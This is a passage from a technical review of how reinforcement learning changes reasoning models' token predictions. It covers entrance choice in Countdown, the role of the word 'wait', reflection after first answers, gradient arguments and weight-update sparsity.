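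But the base model that wrote the text in that study sometimes repeats itself in a loop, and the largest disagreements are likely to come before the loop begins. A response that starts looping a fifth of the way through would have an early peak in disagreement regardless of what the training changed. Removing the repeated passages would show how much of the peak remains.

### The first step in a number puzzle

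A tenth of a long solution covers hundreds of tokens, so these averages can't show whether training changes the first step of the reasoning. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the first step is easy to identify. The player must combine a few numbers to reach a target, using each number once. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, two solutions are 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. Both begin with "4 ×". Zhou and Li call the first number and operator an entrance. A program can list every solution to a puzzle, so they could check which ones a model found.

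Two checkpoints of Qwen2.5-3B, from steps 25 and 275 of PPO training, were used to score 1,530 correct solutions constructed by a program. Between the two checkpoints, the average log-probability of tokens before the first operator fell by 4.50 nats, which makes each token about 90 times less likely on average. For later tokens, it fell by only 0.28 nats, or about 24% in probability. The drop in log-probability per token was 16 times as large before the first operator as for later tokens. In a separate series of models trained with GRPO, it was 11 times as large.

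In the PPO run, the largest drop was at the first number. The keyword classifier would label that number an execution token, but choosing it commits the model to a particular approach. Strategic decisions can therefore occur at tokens other than words like "let" or "but".

As training went on, the model solved more puzzles but found fewer of the possible solutions:

| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Share of all solutions found in 320 attempts |
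|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 33.7% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 11.1% |

The base model found few solutions, partly because it rarely wrote an answer in a valid format. Training first widened the range of solutions and then narrowed it, leaving the final model with less variety than at an early stage of training but slightly more than the base model.

The step-275 model could often still complete approaches that it no longer started. Zhou and Li identified 28 entrances that the model used at step 50 but never in 320 attempts at step 275. When they supplied the entrance, the step-275 model reached a correct solution by that route 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the step-50 model. With only 28 entrances, the increase could be due to chance.

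They also found that, across all 150 puzzles, supplying an entrance raised the share of attempts that reached a solution by the chosen route from 1.8% to 21.2%. Some of this improvement may come from overcoming the effect of unfamiliar text. The 1.8% baseline used neutral text with no entrance, after which the model found any correct solution only 6.0% of the time, compared with 28.5% with its usual prompt.

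The first choice matters unusually much in Countdown, because only six to ten tokens follow it. The pattern is weaker in longer maths problems. Zhou and Li sampled 64 solutions per problem on six sets of maths problems and measured the entropy of the first calculation, meaning how much it varied between samples. This entropy was 30% lower after SimpleRL training for a 7B Qwen model and 41% lower for a 14B one. In one problem about baking cookies, 10 of the base model's 59 correct solutions worked backwards from the final number of cookies, but none of the SimpleRL model's 64 solutions did.

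This loss of variety may depend on how the model was trained. OLMo-3 7B went through supervised training and training on preferred answers before RLVR. Its accuracy rose from 44.7% after the supervised stage to 61.3% after RLVR, while the entropy of its first calculation fell only from 1.19 to 1.14 nats. OLMo-3 also differs from Qwen in its base model and data, so this comparison doesn't show which part of the training preserved the variety.

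### Uncertain predictions and confident ones

The base model's uncertainty indicates which predictions change much more reliably than position does. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* also separately tested each feature that its classifier uses to find the 10% of positions with the highest KL divergence. The scores below are AUROCs, the chance that a feature ranks one of these positions above one outside the 10%, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

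| Feature | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's entropy | 0.945 | 0.960 |
| Probability of its most likely token | 0.945 | 0.963 |
| Position in the response | 0.547 | 0.572 |

Position alone barely beats guessing, so the concentration near the start says little about whether any particular token will change.

Even the full classifier, which combines six features, produces many false positives. At a threshold that catches 90% of the high-KL positions, only 54% of the positions it flags are high-KL on AIME 2024, and 62% on AIME 2025. In a 1,000-token response with 100 high-KL positions, it would find 90 of them and flag another 55 to 77 by mistake. Similarly, *Sparse but Critical* finds some positions where the base model is uncertain but RL training changes little.

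Some link between uncertainty and KL divergence would exist even if training did nothing specific to reasoning. Suppose training only made every distribution sharper, as lowering the temperature to 0.5 would. In the earlier four-token example, where the base model gives "So" 0.45 and "Wait" 0.30, the KL divergence $D(q\,\|\,p)$ would be about 0.07 nats. If the base model instead gave one of two tokens a probability of 0.999, the divergence would be about 0.001 nats. Applying the same change at every position would therefore produce the largest divergences where the base model is uncertain.

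The link also depends on how a study defines change. On a separate set of 1,324 problems, the researchers instead counted a token as changed if its log-probability difference was in the lowest 10%, and the best single feature reached an AUROC of only 0.63. Entropy reached 0.95 on the same data with the KL definition. The researchers consider the log-probability definition noisy because most tokens have a positive log-probability difference.

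Although token changes are strongly linked to the base model's uncertainty, *Sparse but Critical* finds that DAPO also overrides some confident predictions. DAPO's high-divergence positions include many where the base model's entropy was low, while SimpleRL mostly changes uncertain predictions.

The two findings are compatible because a high AUROC allows exceptions. If 95 of every 100 changed positions were more uncertain than every unchanged position, and the other five were less uncertain than every unchanged position, the AUROC would still be 0.95.

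The base model's uncertainty is also likely to miss more of the changes when training lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. In a controlled comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model had been confident at a larger share of high-divergence positions when DAPO used a 28% limit than when it used a stricter 20% limit. The AUROC figures come from a model trained with GRPO, which allows smaller increases in a token's probability at each round than DAPO does.

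## What does "wait" contribute?

"Wait" is the word people most associate with reasoning models, though it makes up only a tiny share of what reasoning training changes. It and similar words became several times more frequent while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, which led to talk of an "aha moment" in which a model learns to re-examine its own work. That account assumes that the word affects the model's reasoning. Writing "Wait" might start a check that the model would otherwise have skipped, but it might also just mark a check that was coming anyway, or be a habit of style with little effect on the answer.

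### A word that goes with wrong answers

In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured how likely reasoning models were to start a paragraph with a given word, using the word's probability after each blank line in a solution. They averaged these probabilities over each solution and compared the averages for solutions that ended in right and wrong answers. Two of their models were R1-32B, DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B, and QwQ-32B, which the Qwen team trained with both supervised and reinforcement learning.

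| Model | Opening word | Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-32B | Therefore | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| R1-32B | Alternatively | 3.7% | 9.0% |
| R1-32B | Wait | 15.4% | 25.8% |
| QwQ-32B | Therefore | 7.6% | 3.6% |
| QwQ-32B | So | 5.6% | 3.7% |
| QwQ-32B | Alternatively | 7.8% | 17.8% |

"Wait" had the largest gap of any word in R1-32B but was not among the words listed for QwQ-32B. The 7B, 14B and 32B versions of DeepSeek's distilled model had similar lists, so the list seems to depend more on training data than on model size.

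This doesn't mean that "wait" leads to mistakes. If a model writes it mainly when a solution is going badly, it will write it most on the problems it is most likely to fail. Suppose a model attempts 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones (the numbers are invented):

| Problems | Correct with "wait" | Correct without "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Hard | 24 of 80 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
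| All | 43 of 100 (43%) | 76 of 100 (76%) |

Solutions with "wait" do better on the easy problems and on the hard ones, yet they do much worse overall.

Hwang and colleagues also blocked words and measured average accuracy over three tests. In R1-32B, blocking the words associated with right answers lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 80.2%, while blocking those associated with wrong answers ("wait", "alternatively", "but", "in" and "if") lowered it to 77.3%. So the words associated with wrong answers were, if anything, more useful, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of "wait" from that of the other four.

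### Before and after the answer becomes likely

The same study tracked how close a model was to the answer as it wrote. The researchers cut a solution off at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability of the correct answer. For a multi-digit answer, they multiplied the probabilities of the digits, each given the ones before it. In solutions that ended correctly, this probability usually jumped instead of rising steadily. The researchers called a "wait" before the jump a rethink and one after it a recall. After the jump, the model was typically double-checking something it had already worked out.

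They compared R1-32B, trained on about 800,000 examples, with s1.1-32B, trained on about 1,000 reasoning texts. Before the jump, s1.1-32B wrote "wait" about 1.5 times as often. But in R1-32B, the answer's probability was about four times as likely to rise by more than 80 percentage points within 384 tokens after a rethink. The model with less training seems to have learned the word but learned less well when to use it.

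Another possible explanation is that R1-32B, as the more accurate model, has an answer probability that rises more often after any sentence, whether or not it begins with "wait". Measuring the rise after randomly chosen sentences would show how much of it is specific to "wait". Hwang and colleagues describe their findings as correlations.

### Forcing the word in

Researchers can avoid the problem of correlation by inserting "Wait" themselves. The best-known method is budget forcing, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced in *s1* (2025). When the model is about to stop reasoning, the software blocks the ending and adds "Wait" to make it continue. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the extra "waits" add up until the answer becomes likely, but they did not test this. Budget forcing also gives the model more tokens, so any gain could come from the extra reasoning rather than the word. The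 method was also designed for a model that had already been trained on texts full of "wait".

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested "wait" on Qwen3-4B-Base using rules that imitated common edits by the RL-trained model. It used the same 120 AIME problems as its token-replacement experiments, again with 16 attempts at each. One rule forced "Wait" whenever the base model began a section heading immediately after a formula. Another forced "Re", as in "Re-examining", at similar places. A gentler version of the second rule added a constant to the score of "Re" instead of forcing it. Adding 2 multiplies the token's odds by about 7, and adding 4 multiplies them by about 55.

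| Rule | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00% | 30.00% |
| Force "Wait" | 4.48% | 20.83% |
| Force "Re" | 4.32% | 10.83% |
| Force both | 2.29% | 8.33% |
| Add 2 to the score of "Re" | 8.54% | 24.17% |
| Add 4 to the score of "Re" | 8.49% | 24.17% |

Forcing the words clearly reduced accuracy. The gentler version produced small drops in pass@1 that are within the normal variation between runs, but no sign of a gain. Combining forced "Wait" with the opening "Alright" gave the lowest accuracy, 0.26% (5 correct responses out of 1,920), even though the opening alone had raised accuracy.

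Accuracy still fell to 6.25% under a further rule that inserted "Wait" only where it was already among the base model's five most likely tokens, so the harm doesn't seem to come only from the earlier rules putting it in places where the base model would never write it. All 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong, and a rough calculation suggests this isn't simply because they were the hardest problems. The rule inserted nothing in 1,472 responses, of which 117 were correct. Without any rule, the base model gets between about 157 and 197 of 1,920 responses right, depending on the run. The other 448 responses should therefore have included roughly 40 to 80 correct ones, but with the insertions only three were correct.

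Part of the damage may come from repetition. In responses where this rule fired, it often fired four to ten times. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports a similar effect in a small distilled model, where inserting a single "wait" made the word about 100 times as likely at later positions.

The same word can help when the RL-trained model chooses where it goes. One AIME problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers satisfy an equation. The base model never gave the right answer, 117, in 16 attempts. In one RL-REPLACE response, the solution added 51 pairs of one kind to 67 of another and got 118. The base model would have started a new heading next, but the RL-trained model supplied "Wait" instead, followed by a question about overlap between the two groups. The base model then wrote most of the check, which showed that one pair belonged to both groups and corrected the total to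 117.

The first rule targets positions like this one, where a heading comes just after a formula. But most such headings don't follow a counting mistake, and forcing "Wait" there interrupts a solution that may be going well. The RL-trained model also supplied 83 other tokens in that response, so the correction can't be attributed to "Wait" alone.

A well-placed doubt can also fail to correct an error. In one geometry problem, the solution assumed that the diagonals of a rhombus lay along the two axes. The RL-trained model then supplied "Wait", and a question followed about whether this assumption was necessary. It wasn't, but the solution kept it and got the wrong answer.

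### Taking the word out

If "wait" were essential, blocking it should lower accuracy. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, blocked a list of common reflection words, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and "maybe". They did this by giving every token that contained one of these words a very low score. On AIME, accuracy barely changed and the solutions became shorter:

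| Model | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 71.3% | −16% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 68.0% | −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 69.3% | −26% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2025 | 59.3% | 62.7% | −23% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 81.3% | 83.3% | −16% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 64.4% | −14% |

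Each test had 30 problems and five runs, so a difference of two points is only three attempts out of 150. The rises and falls in the table are therefore probably noise. Responses that hit the length limit counted as wrong, which gives shorter solutions a small advantage.

Without the words, three smaller, distilled Qwen3 models lost more than 5 points of accuracy on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang, Feng and colleagues conclude that distilled models depend more on these words than models trained with reinforcement learning do. But the distilled models had 4 to 14 billion parameters and the model they were compared with had 32 billion, so size could also explain the difference.

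Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, added a useful control. They blocked a longer list of words in two distilled models, then blocked random words or equally common words instead. Their pass@1 results on AIME 2024 were:

| Words blocked | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1% | 21.6% |
| Reflection words | 10.1% | 23.4% |
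| Random words | 7.3% | 20.1% |
| Equally common words | 10.0% | 20.5% |

The smaller model lost five points without the reflection words, but it lost at least as much when the researchers blocked other words. So some of the harm in removal experiments probably comes from blocking words of any kind. Their list of reflection words was also very broad, including words like "I", "we" and "let". *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* penalised only eight reflection words in the same 1.5B model and found little loss of accuracy on its own set of problems, with responses about 1,000 tokens shorter.

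The results for the 7B model also need some caution. Yu and colleagues stopped every response at 4,096 tokens, whereas QwQ-32B's solutions in the previous study averaged over 14,000 tokens on the same test. Under that limit, blocking words could help simply by letting more solutions finish.

These experiments show that a model can do much of its checking without words like "wait", using other words instead, but none of them removes checking itself. With the usual words blocked, Qwen3-32B still rejected an invalid solution to an equation and tested the remaining one, but it no longer worked through the same algebra five times. Yu and colleagues also found models verifying and revising their work without the usual markers.

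### Most checks confirm the first answer

Blocking a word does not show whether the checking is worthwhile. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after a model first states a possible answer. They used another language model to find every possible answer stated in solutions from eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. They counted the text between one stated answer and the next as a reflection.

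Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first stated answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure understates how useful the checks are, because a model that gets the right answer and then checks it five times adds five reflections that had nothing to correct. Counting wrong answers is a fairer measure. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B at its first stated answer, it used 30% fewer tokens, but its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so it gave about a quarter more wrong answers (19.1% instead of 15.3%).

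Better checking explains little of the improvement from training. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. In the 7B model, the accuracy of the first answer rose by 7.7 points and the contribution of later reflections by 0.1. In the 32B model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3.

Supervised training gave a similar result. The researchers cut off the teacher's solutions at different points, from the first stated answer to the sixth, and kept the total number of training tokens the same. Students trained on the longest versions were about 4 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest, and nearly all of that gain was in their first answers. It made no clear difference whether the teacher's reflections corrected mistakes or only confirmed right answers.

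This method misses an important use of "wait", which is to correct a mistake before the model has stated any answer. Such a correction counts as part of the first try, so better checking along the way could be one reason first answers improve.

### Large gains without the word

Some models improve a great deal without learning to write "wait". Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, examined 18 models trained by reinforcement learning directly from base models that almost never used the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, and 17 of the 18 trained models still used "wait" less than once per 20,000 tokens. Other phrases such as "hmm" or "let me check" didn't take its place. One model, trained from Qwen2.5-32B, went from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Its base model scored so low partly because the prompt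 format didn't suit it, so better reasoning doesn't account for all of the 80-point gain.

The exception was a model trained from Qwen3-4B-Base, the base model used in the forced-"Wait" experiments. Kou and colleagues suspect that the base model's pretraining data already contained examples of the habit, but they couldn't confirm it.

In most cases "wait" came from the training text. For OLMo-3 7B, whose developers released intermediate versions, the word appeared at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the first stage of pretraining and 4 times per 1,000 after a later stage that included reasoning texts. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from about 5 to nearly 13. But when Kou and colleagues trained the same base model with their own version of GRPO, the word became slightly less common.

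They also ran the reverse experiment, teaching a 1.5B model to write "Wait" by fine-tuning it on 512 correct solutions whose sentences began with the word, then training it with GRPO. During GRPO, the model's use of the word fell from 7.5 per 1,000 tokens to none in over three million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. Many of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the length limit and earned no reward, which could have penalised long-winded habits in general. But the word still almost disappeared with a much higher limit.

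So "wait" isn't necessary for large gains, at least on problems of this difficulty. It may still help a model that has learned to organise its checks around it.

### Inside the model just before "wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked for what makes a model write "wait". They used a crosscoder on DeepSeek's distilled Llama-8B and its base model. A crosscoder is a small network that learns to rebuild the internal activations of two models from one shared list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and each corresponds to a direction in the activations.

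For each of the 32,768 features, they estimated how much the probability of "wait" would fall if they switched the feature off:

$$\hat m_j = f_j \,\bigl(v_j \cdot \nabla_a M\bigr)$$

Here $M$ is the total probability of "wait" in its various spellings, $f_j$ is how active feature $j$ is, $v_j$ is its direction in the distilled model, and $\nabla_a M$ is how $M$ responds to small changes in the activations $a$. They averaged this over 620 texts that stopped just before the first "wait", then studied the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

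The features that made "wait" more likely were mostly active where the model was backtracking. The features that made it less likely were active in more varied places, including the ends of solutions and points where the model started again, and more of them were specific to the distilled model. This suggests that training added signals both for and against writing "wait", though the crosscoder's sorting of features into "base", "shared" and "distilled" isn't fully reliable.

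Strengthening a feature from the first group often made the model write "WaitWait…" over and over, and weakening it made the word disappear. On 100 maths problems, strengthening one such feature for the first 100 tokens cut accuracy from 81% to 61%. Doing the same with three features from the second group left accuracy between 79% and 84%. As with the forced insertions, pushing the model toward "wait" regardless of context made it perform worse.

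### The word and the decision to use it

What seems to matter is whether "wait" comes when something is wrong. Kou and colleagues tested this directly in OLMo-3. They gave the model the correct first steps of a solution, or the same steps with one arithmetic error added, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences:

| Model | After an error | After correct steps |
|---|---|---|
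| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

The base model was already more than twice as likely to write "wait" after an error as after a correct solution. Reinforcement learning widened the gap from 27 to 48 percentage points, though the trained model still wrote an unnecessary "wait" after a quarter of the correct solutions. A rule that inserted the word after every formula would produce no gap.

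In this model, training improved the timing of "wait" as well as raising its frequency. The test doesn't show how often the model went on to fix the error, and the rhombus problem shows that it may not. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* proposes letting the RL-trained model supply only its reflective words, at the positions it chooses, and comparing the result with a rule that inserts them equally often. If accuracy rose only when the model chose the positions, the gain would come from the timing. If accuracy rose in neither case, most of the RL-trained model's advantage would probably come from the ordinary words it supplies around "wait".

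## Why does reinforcement learning change so few tokens?

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so training pushes toward a higher probability for every token in a successful solution, including commas. Yet most predictions barely change. There are several compatible explanations, and the first concerns how strongly training pushes on each token.

### Confident predictions get small pushes

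*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* derives the size of the push. Suppose the model draws token $k$, to which it had given probability $p$. Training changes the scores $z_j$ to raise or lower $\log \pi(k)$, and the softmax formula gives the effect of each score:

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(k)}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} 1-p & \text{if } j = k \\ -\pi(j) & \text{if } j \ne k \end{cases}$$

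The probabilities of all the other tokens add up to $1-p$, so the absolute values of these effects add up to $2(1-p)$. Training multiplies them by a weight $w$, which is the attempt's advantage times the importance ratio (the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt). The total push on the scores is therefore

$$2|w|(1-p)$$

unless the clip has switched it off. With the same $w$, a token drawn at $p = 0.99$ gets a push of $0.02|w|$ and a token drawn at $p = 0.2$ gets $1.6|w|$, which is 80 times as large. In one DAPO training step that the researchers examined, low-probability tokens were rare but accounted for most of the total gradient.

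Pushes from different attempts can also cancel. In a simplified model with one choice and one reward, the average push on option $v$ is

$$\pi(v)\,\bigl(R(v) - \bar R\bigr)$$

where $R(v)$ is the average reward after choosing $v$ and $\bar R$ is the average reward overall. Suppose there are two options and the better one succeeds 20 percentage points more often. If the model splits its probability evenly, the push on each score is 0.05. If it gives one option 0.99, the push is about 0.002. And if both options succeed equally often, the average push is zero however undecided the model is. So a prediction should move much only where the model is uncertain and the choice affects the answer. Most tokens in a solution fail at least one of those conditions.

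The same paper tested whether low-probability tokens are needed for learning. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, using top-p sampling to generate the model's training responses. A top-p of 0.95 reduced accuracy substantially, and lower values reduced it further.

This is good evidence that training needs unlikely tokens, but weaker evidence about gradient size. With a top-p of 0.95, the model never tries an alternative to a token with a probability of 0.95 or more. Its attempts become more alike, and it can lose a whole line of reasoning because it can't sample the token that would have started it. An experiment that left sampling unchanged and discarded only the gradient from low-probability tokens would separate the two effects.

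### The model learns from its own text

The formula $2|w|(1-p)$ applies to both reinforcement learning and supervised training, so it can't by itself explain why reinforcement learning changes fewer tokens. In SFT distillation, $w$ is 1 for every token the teacher wrote.

What differs, as noted earlier, is how often an unlikely token appears in the training text. If the teacher gives token $v$ probability $q(v)$, the average push on its score under SFT is

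$$q(v) - \pi(v)$$

Suppose the student assigns "Wait" a probability of 0.01 and the teacher assigns it 0.90, so the SFT push is 0.89. Under reinforcement learning with rewards of 0 and 1, the push is at most about 0.01, even if "Wait" always leads to success and everything else to failure. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would raise this to about 0.1. But in 85% of groups of sixteen attempts, no attempt would have "Wait" at that point.

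SFT also trains the student to copy choices that don't affect the answer. If the teacher writes "maybe" where the student would write "perhaps", SFT keeps adjusting the student's probabilities until they match the teacher's. Reinforcement learning doesn't consistently push the student to swap the words. This fits the result in *RL's Razor* that training a model on its own correct attempts kept it closer to its starting point than training it on outside text.

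### Training only at the uncertain positions

If uncertain positions carry most of the useful signal, training could use only those positions. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with DAPO on three Qwen3 base models, keeping the gradient from only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch.

| Base model | Tokens used | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six maths tests |
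|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | All | 55.8% | 45.6% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Top 20% | 63.5% | 56.7% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | All | 45.2% | 38.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | Top 20% | 50.4% | 42.9% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | All | 33.3% | 25.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Top 20% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 54.2% |

Training on only 20% of the tokens did not lower accuracy, and it clearly improved the two larger models. Training the 8B model on only the other 80% gave much lower accuracy than ordinary DAPO. The 8B model did about equally well whether the cut-off was 10%, 20% or 50% of tokens, while the larger models did slightly worse with 10% than with 20%.

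Part of this follows from the gradient formula. About half the tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote in a separate test had entropy below 0.01 nats, so nearly all the probability was on one token and there was little gradient to discard. The improvement in the larger models is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues suggest that low-entropy tokens limit exploration, since the models trained on the highest-entropy 20% of tokens stayed more uncertain during training. Those models also wrote longer solutions, averaging about 7,200 tokens for the 32B model instead of 5,800, and the extra length may account for some of the gain.

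The discarded tokens weren't all trivial, either. In the Qwen3-8B text, the top fifth of tokens by entropy started at 0.672 nats, about the entropy of a 60/40 choice between two tokens, so a 70/30 choice between two different methods would fall in the discarded 80%.

There is little evidence from models outside the Qwen family. Llama-3.1-8B initially solved only about 1% of the training problems, so Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 10,000 solutions by Qwen3-32B before starting DAPO. Training on the top 20% of tokens again worked better, but both versions scored so low on AIME 2024 that they consider the result less convincing.

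Two later findings count against the stronger claim that reinforcement learning changes predictions only at uncertain positions. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* found that entropy was the least efficient rule for choosing which tokens to replace, and *Sparse but Critical* found that DAPO overrides some confident predictions. Neither finding contradicts the training experiment. Every position shares the same weights, so a gradient from an uncertain position can change a confident prediction elsewhere.

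Training also leaves the set of uncertain positions mostly unchanged. After 1,360 steps of DAPO on Qwen3-14B, the most uncertain fifth of positions still had an 86.7% overlap with the base model's. The large updates therefore probably affected the same kinds of position throughout training.

### Choosing among ways to solve a problem

A single token can commit the model to a whole approach, so a few changed tokens could mean that training mainly changes which approach the model takes. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a theory. In their model, a question leads to a choice of reasoning pattern $r$, and the pattern then leads to a right or wrong answer with a fixed success rate $s(r)$. If training maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model, the best possible policy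 is

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(r) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(r)\, e^{s(r)/\beta}$$

Suppose a model uses pattern A 10% of the time and pattern B 90% of the time, and that A succeeds 90% of the time and B 50%. Its accuracy starts at 54%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal model uses A about 86% of the time and accuracy rises to about 84%, though the model has become no better at carrying out either pattern. If a single word decides between A and B, the prediction of that word could be the only one that changes. With $\beta = 0.001$, which is closer to common practice, the optimal model uses A almost always.

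Reaching the optimum can take very long. With no KL penalty, each pattern gets a push of $\pi(r)\,(s(r) - \text{accuracy})$, so a common, fairly good pattern can outgrow a rare, excellent one. Suppose three patterns have these shares and success rates (the numbers are invented):

| Pattern | Share of attempts | Success rate | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and excellent | 5% | 90% | +0.021 |
| Common and fairly good | 70% | 60% | +0.077 |
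| Poor | 25% | 10% | −0.098 |

At 49% accuracy, the fairly good pattern gains almost four times as fast as the excellent one, which takes over only after overall accuracy has passed 60%. Chen and colleagues prove that their bound on this delay can grow faster than exponentially as the best pattern gets rarer. Training converges quickly when the starting model's accuracy is already above the success rate of every pattern but the best. Supervised training in the same model instead reproduces the mix of good and bad patterns in its data.

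To test the idea, the researchers used PPO to train models on number puzzles, long sums and hard maths problems. They used DeepSeek-V3 to sort the puzzle and maths solutions into patterns, then measured each pattern's success rate by giving a model the start of a solution that followed that pattern. After training, the models used the more successful patterns more often. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs*, the 2026 version of the work, adds that training mainly affects a sparse set of critical tokens and that the patterns' success rates stay relatively stable.

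The theory assumes that reinforcement learning doesn't improve execution, so it can't show this. The 2025 version reports only that success rates "sometimes" stayed nearly the same. The theory also doesn't specify how many tokens a pattern takes up. Choosing to work backwards might take only one word, while a habit of checking each step would involve choices throughout the solution.

### Few changed weights are a separate matter

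A language model computes its predictions using billions of numbers called weights or parameters. Reinforcement learning may change few tokens because it changes few weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights stayed the same. For R1-Zero the figure was 86.0%. After supervised training, only 6% to 15% of the weights were unchanged.

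Two training runs were then repeated with updates limited to the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models matched or beat the original trained models on the chosen tests, and over 90% of their weights agreed with the originals.

Limits on drift explain little of this sparsity, since GRPO left 69.8% of weights unchanged with a KL penalty and 68.8% without one. The source of the training text seemed to matter more. Supervised training on a model's own correct solutions left about 91% of weights unchanged, while ordinary supervised training left about 7%. These two figures come from different base models, however.

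Later work attributes much of the sparsity to rounding. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001 after training. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a threshold that scales with the size of each weight, and found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with typically 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised training. In some models, then, reinforcement learning had changed most of the weights.

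*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) examined single training steps. About 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% looked the same after the step. This is because models usually run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that loses any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. For a weight of 0.01, that threshold is about 0.00004, while a typical reinforcement learning step is about 0.000003. Training software keeps a more precise copy in which small steps add up, so this weight might visibly change after a dozen or so steps in the same direction. Across five kinds of reinforcement learning, *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also attributes the small number of visible changes to the conversion into the 16-bit format, not to the update itself. Supervised training tends to use larger steps, which alone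 would make more of its changes visible.

An update can also be small in the number of directions that matter for performance, even if it changes every weight in a matrix. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that the strongest direction in the update alone recovers over 99% of the performance gain.

The number of changed weights, even if measured correctly, is a poor guide to the number of changed tokens. The model uses the same weights at every position, so changing one weight that feeds the score of "Wait" would affect the probability of "Wait" throughout a solution. Conversely, training could alter every weight and leave most predictions nearly intact. For example, if a broad change narrowed the gap between the top two scores by 0.5 at every position, a first choice with probability 0.99 would drop only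 to about 0.984, while one with probability 0.62 would drop to 0.50, a tie with the second choice.

### Opposite weightings both help

The simplest reading of all this is that a few tokens matter, so training should concentrate on them. *Sparse but Critical* tested that reading by multiplying each token's advantage by

$$1 + s\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha K}} - \frac12\right)$$

where $K$ estimates how far the prediction has moved since the previous round of training and $s$ sets the strength. A positive $\alpha$ gives extra weight to predictions that are moving, and a negative $\alpha$ gives them less. Where $K$ is zero, the weight is exactly 1 in both versions, so they treat the same tokens in opposite ways.

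*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* ran a similar comparison using the probability of each token. Both studies trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO and averaged accuracy over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and another competition, AMC:

| Study | Tokens given relatively more weight | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *Sparse but Critical* | None | 42.48% |
| *Sparse but Critical* | Those whose predictions are moving | 45.05% |
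| *Sparse but Critical* | Those whose predictions are stable | 44.92% |
| *On the Direction of RLVR Updates* | None | 42.12% |
| *On the Direction of RLVR Updates* | Low-probability tokens | 43.75% |
| *On the Direction of RLVR Updates* | High-probability tokens | 43.11% |

Giving the moving positions less weight helped about as much as giving them more, which suggests that learning at those positions isn't all that matters. Chance could explain some of this, since the first study averaged only three runs per setting and its baseline had a spread of 1.35 points. The high-probability version in the second study also used a tighter limit on increases in probability, so its score doesn't reflect the weighting alone.

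The first study's divergence also differs from the one that defines a changed token, because it compares the model with its own previous version rather than with the base model. So a prediction that moved far from the base model early in training and then settled would count as stable.

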